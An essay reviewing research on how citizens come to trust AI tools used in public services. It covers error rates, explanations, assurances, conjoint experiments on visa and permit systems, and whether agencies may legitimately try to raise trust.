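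It is broadly sensible to give a supplier's accuracy figure less weight than a long run of results on one's own cases, which is stronger evidence. But citizens seldom have such a record, because most claimants encounter a benefits tool only once or twice a year and may never find out whether it was right. They therefore depend on the stated figure much more than staff do, and people don't always use stated figures well.

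*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports a set of experiments in which people tried to tell deceptive writing from genuine writing with help from a model. Their trust in the model's predictions generally fell as its claimed accuracy fell. But even a claim of 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers, made people trust the predictions more than no claim at all. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency, which is a good reason for agencies to publish counts such as "wrongly flagged 95 of 950 correct claims" next to any percentage.

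Stating a tool's accuracy may not reliably increase trust either. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another experiment on spotting deception, guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. People did trust the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they were using some of their own judgement.

People notice very large differences in accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and measured trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. Every version of a more accurate classifier ranked at least as high in trust as every version of a less accurate one. Accuracy also influenced trust more than whether the explanations were faithful to how the classifier worked. Few agencies will choose between tools with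 accuracies as far apart as 3% and 97%.

Trust may respond less to changes in accuracy over time. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes a study in which about 150 people watched an image-recognition system get better, get worse or stay the same. The change had no statistically significant effect on their trust, although a study of this size could have missed a modest effect. Some participants also corrected the system's mistakes. These participants apparently noticed when the system improved, because they were more likely to think it was updating correctly than when it stayed the same. Yet they trusted the system less than people who only watched, however its accuracy changed. An agency that asks the public to report a chatbot's mistakes could therefore lose trust while improving the chatbot, but it should still ask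 for those reports.

### Choosing between systems with different error rates

People respond to accuracy more clearly when they can compare two systems side by side. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) report a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK, run in December 2019. Each person saw pairs of imaginary systems for processing work visas or parking permits and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied each system's accuracy, cost, right of appeal and other features to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

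| Feature of the system | Visas | Parking permits, officials have little discretion | Parking permits, officials have much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 points | +7 | +4 |
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Algorithm makes 25% of the decision instead of all of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

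Accuracy met both parts of the test here, since people were more likely to choose the more accurate systems and less likely to choose the less accurate ones. Cost was the only other feature with an effect at least as large in all three tasks. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts the number of mistakes by a factor of 20, but the response was fairly modest. Assuming the three accuracy levels appeared equally often, visa systems with 80% accuracy won about 41% of their comparisons and those with 99% won about 59%. For permits where officials had much discretion, removing the right of appeal reduced support for a system slightly more than raising accuracy from 80% to 99% increased it.

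Horvath and colleagues expected people to be more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm when a human was involved, but found little evidence of this. The public may have been wiser on this point than the people who wrote many of the policies Green criticises, which rely on an official to make up for a poor tool.

The study used invented accuracy rates and showed them to people in a neat table when they chose. Real claimants rarely see such figures or get to choose. A single accuracy rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes are wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals.

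*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, a German study, describes two conjoint experiments in which more than 3,000 people chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. Participants were willing to give up transparency and stakeholder involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness. But the study defined effectiveness only as sensitivity, the share of actual cases a tool detects, and a burglary tool that flagged every street would score perfectly on that measure. People can respond to a sensitivity figure and still choose the worse tool if they aren't told the false positive rate.

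An agency could run a similar experiment with its own results. The hypothetical benefits agency might show 400 people the real record of its tool, which wrongly flags 10% of correct claims. It could show another 400 the record of a version it had rejected for wrongly flagging 30%, clearly labeled as an earlier version. If the share willing to accept the tool differed between the two groups by less than about 7 percentage points, the margin of error, the agency would have no good evidence that its figures influenced people's willingness to accept the tool.

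### Promises and explanations

Agencies offer the public assurances more often than error rates. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested such assurances in two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three hypothetical government projects that would use AI to spot damaged roads, pick out suspicious tax returns and track crowds at events. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security.

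Randomly chosen groups then read about safeguards. In the first experiment, these included supervision by independent lawyers, a promise that every decision would be explainable, and limits on where the data came from. In the second, they included human review of the AI's output, checks for discrimination, and secure records of who had accessed the data. The safeguards made little difference to people's attitudes. A combination of fairness and security measures seemed to help slightly, but the result wasn't robust. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their attitudes far better.

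The experiments are good evidence that assurances do little to raise trust, but they don't show that citizens ignore evidence, because participants were given little of it. The safeguards were promises about hypothetical projects. Saying that officials "thoroughly evaluate" a computer's output doesn't show that they catch its mistakes, so a careful reader would be right not to become more trusting. The experiments don't settle whether a published error rate would do more.

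Explaining an algorithm's decisions seems to raise trust more than giving people access to the algorithm. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared these two forms of transparency in two scenarios, one where a government refused a visa and one where it suspected someone of welfare fraud. Explanation had the more pronounced effect on trust, and some of that effect extended to the human decision-maker, but the results did not hold equally in both scenarios. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues, listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications under the same title, had a mixed outcome. Explanation again raised trust, but access to the algorithm mattered too.

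It makes sense that an explanation would matter more than access to an algorithm's code, since few people could learn much from the code. A refused applicant who learns that the agency counted a loan as income can check whether that is true. But an explanation may raise trust even without such useful information. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments (717 and 1,005 participants) with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to make recommendations to citizens. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The paper suggests that people may be responding to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains.

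If that is right, explanations fail the second half of the test, because an agency could add a polite paragraph to a bad tool's output and raise trust by about as much.

### What else might drive trust

One rival explanation is that people are judging the agency rather than the tool. *Fiduciary Responsibility* (Harper and Weber, 2023) applies a sociological theory in which the public's trust depends on whether an institution seems competent and seems to act with integrity. The OECD's survey fits this fairly well. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, and the strongest predictor of optimism is confidence that the government will regulate new technologies properly. But the same people answered both questions in the same survey, so people who are generally hopeful would produce the same pattern. People in countries with high trust in government are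 not reliably more optimistic about AI.

Judging a tool by its owner can be reasonable. Most patients trust a blood test because they trust the hospital, and if the hospital checks its equipment, their trust is indirectly based on evidence. This trust is misplaced when an agency has a good reputation but hasn't checked its tool.

People's prior beliefs about caseworkers and machines also affect their trust. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, 2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP food assistance and been refused at least once. The interviewees tried a chatbot that the researchers had built from GPT-4o and an official policy manual. Some assumed that AI would apply the rules more harshly than a caseworker, while others expected it to be neutral. Some thought caseworkers were more accurate, though none of the interviewees had figures comparing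 the two.

One applicant said a caseworker had lied in their file by recording earnings of tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant thought AI would be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of the caseworkers' experience.

Five of the ten interviewees accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, despite warnings that it could be wrong. Jo and colleagues call this overtrust. They may be right, but they had only tested the chatbot informally with two experts, and accepting its answers was reasonable if it was nearly always correct. They recommend publishing the accuracy of both caseworkers and AI, measured against official policy, though they doubt whether this would overcome deeply held beliefs. The interviewees all came from an online forum and most had degrees, so the study is better at showing what such beliefs look like than how common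 they are.

The stakes may change how much people care about accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Some of Jo and colleagues' interviewees were happy for AI to collect routine facts but wanted a person to interview them about their circumstances. In the British experiment, participants gave accuracy more weight for visas than for parking permits. Visas matter more to the applicant, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, and the participants weren't applying for visas themselves. The German participants made similar trade-offs for burglary and skin cancer.

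People also judge a system by whether they like its decisions. In *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, Lünich and Kieslich (2021) told 1,602 Germans that either a computer or human decision-makers had given priority to either teachers or prisoners. People thought the decision less legitimate when it favoured the group they wouldn't have chosen. Trust in the decision-maker, whether computer or human, didn't reduce this effect. The researchers conclude that the public may not see a trustworthy system as legitimate, although they measured how far people trusted the systems, not whether the systems deserved it. Even so, evidence of accuracy can't win over someone who objects to the policy the tool carries out. Officials show a similar tendency. The Dutch police officers studied by Selten and colleagues were more willing to follow advice that agreed with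 them.

Finally, a single visible failure can outweigh a good record. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* cites research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human predictions overall. Kleizen and colleagues interviewed campaigning organisations and found that these groups drew on well-known scandals to judge new projects and paid little attention to each project's safeguards.

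Losing trust after one mistake can be rational. Suppose a claimant thinks a tool is equally likely to get 1% or 10% of cases wrong, and then receives a wrong decision. The mistake is ten times as likely with the worse tool, so the claimant should be about 91% sure that the tool is the worse one. A correct decision is only 1.1 times as likely with the better tool (0.99 ÷ 0.90). It would therefore take about 24 correct decisions in a row to bring the claimant back to even odds, and few claimants will receive that many.

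A single mistake reported in a newspaper is hardly any evidence about a tool's error rate, because a journalist went looking for it. In 100,000 cases, a tool with a 1% error rate would make about 1,000 mistakes and one with a 10% error rate about 10,000, so a journalist could find an example from either. A single case can still be excellent evidence of a particular fault, as one tribunal ruling was in the Robodebt scheme.

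Together, these studies suggest that people adjust their trust to a tool's accuracy when they experience that accuracy repeatedly or can compare clear figures. Citizens seldom get either kind of evidence, so they usually rely on what they already think of the agency and of computers.

### Whether a low error rate is enough

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people and institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give others evidence to judge them by, rather than aim for more trust, because trusting those who don't deserve it does harm. On this view, an agency with a bad tool should want the public to distrust the tool.

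Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust that comes from understanding how a model reasons from trust that comes from evidence about how it behaves, such as test results. Either kind can be warranted, so a claimant can have good reason to trust a tool without understanding it, as long as somebody has tested it on the right task and the claimant has reason to believe the tester.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results without following every step. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so requiring this would mean that nobody could ever be justified in believing its results. They draw on reliabilism, a theory in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing their eyes without knowing how the retina works. Evidence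 that a simulation is reliable can come from tests against known results, checks that small changes don't greatly alter its results, its past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

This defence of opaque tools is also a useful discipline for a public body, because the agency must state which belief the tool supports. With the hypothetical benefits tool, about 98.8% of unflagged claims are correct, but only about 30% of flagged claims contain an error. An official may therefore have good grounds for believing that an unflagged claim is correct, but a flag justifies only a second look at the claim, not the belief that the claimant has made a mistake.

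Suppose an agency has a far better tool, which is right in 99% of the cases where it recommends refusing a benefit. The agency refuses 10,000 people on its advice and gives the 99% figure as its only reason. About 100 of those people should have received the benefit, but they can't tell from the letter that they are among the 100, because everyone gets the same one. Some of them may know a fact that would change the decision, such as the end of a job, but not know that it matters.

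Even an accurate 99% reliability figure can be the wrong kind of ground for a refusal. If 99% of applicants from one postcode fail a residence test, a tool that refuses everyone who lives there is right 99% of the time for that postcode. But the legal question is whether the individual applicant meets the test, and the tool hasn't considered anything that applicant has done. An applicant who meets the test and is refused would have a fair complaint, even if no other method made fewer mistakes.

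Durán and Formanek could reply that they were explaining when someone may believe a result, not when the state may act on it against a person. That seems right, and it limits what a benefits agency can justify with their argument. A tool's reliability can justify an official in believing that a claim is probably ineligible. But an official who refuses the claim also owes the claimant the rule and the facts behind the decision, so that the claimant can dispute them.

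The agency can often provide those reasons without explaining the algorithm. If the tool flags a claim and an official then finds that the claimant's savings were above the limit, the savings are the reason. But the official has to establish this from the evidence.

Giving reasons also doesn't make up for lower accuracy. Suppose the agency replaced the opaque tool with one that gives clear reasons but gets 3% of its refusals wrong. Out of 10,000 refusals, 300 would be mistaken instead of 100. If one in ten of those 300 people used the reasons to appeal and won, 270 would still go without their money. Even if nobody successfully challenged the opaque tool, claimants would have to get two-thirds of the second tool's mistakes corrected to bring the number of people wrongly refused down to the same level. The argument for giving reasons must therefore rest on what the state owes a person it turns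 away, as well as on catching errors. An agency should require both reasons and a low error rate, without trading one for the other.

### Whether an agency may try to raise trust

Too little trust can hurt people as well. If a chatbot gives correct advice about food assistance and eligible families avoid the chatbot because they assume it will report them for fraud, some will miss out on money they need. An agency may reasonably try to change their minds, and O'Neill's position allows this as long as the agency does so by giving them good evidence.

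But agencies also benefit from trust in ways unrelated to families. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* notes that they need it to secure funding, resources and authorisation for AI projects. Developers have a similar interest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* describes computer scientists building AI in ways they hope will earn trust and so increase uptake. A manager aiming for a higher trust score can do equally well by improving the tool or, at lower cost, the leaflet.

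A fair rule is that an agency may use a method of raising trust only if the same method would lower trust in a bad tool. Publishing the results of an independent test meets this rule, because bad results would reduce trust. A friendly interface, a minister's endorsement, an explanation that contains nothing to check and a vague claim that the tool is "tested" all fail it, because they could raise trust in a bad tool as easily as in a good one.

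True statements can also mislead. The benefits agency could accurately say that its tool classifies nearly nine in ten claims correctly. A person who has just received a letter about a flagged claim would probably take this to mean that the claim is almost certainly wrong, when about seven in ten flagged claims contain no error. The letter should include that figure. Likewise, saying that "an official makes the final decision" is misleading if the agency knows but doesn't disclose that its officials confirm 40% of the wrong flags.

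Agencies should also be careful about using trust in one tool to win acceptance for another. The OECD suggests that governments start with uses the public already supports, such as better services, to build credibility for more sensitive uses later. Starting with low-risk uses is sensible because mistakes do less damage. But a chatbot's good record on opening hours is no evidence that a fraud detector is accurate. To earn trust in the fraud detector, an agency would have to test it and publish those results too.

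Kleizen and colleagues advise governments not to expect quick gains in trust from a well-designed project. They think ethical guidelines may be more useful for preventing scandals than for raising trust, and suggest involving citizens and campaigning organisations directly. Involving them would also give an agency a better check on its own motives than a survey could. If a claimants' group helps choose the test cases and sees the results before launch, the agency has to accept that the group may tell everyone not to trust the tool.
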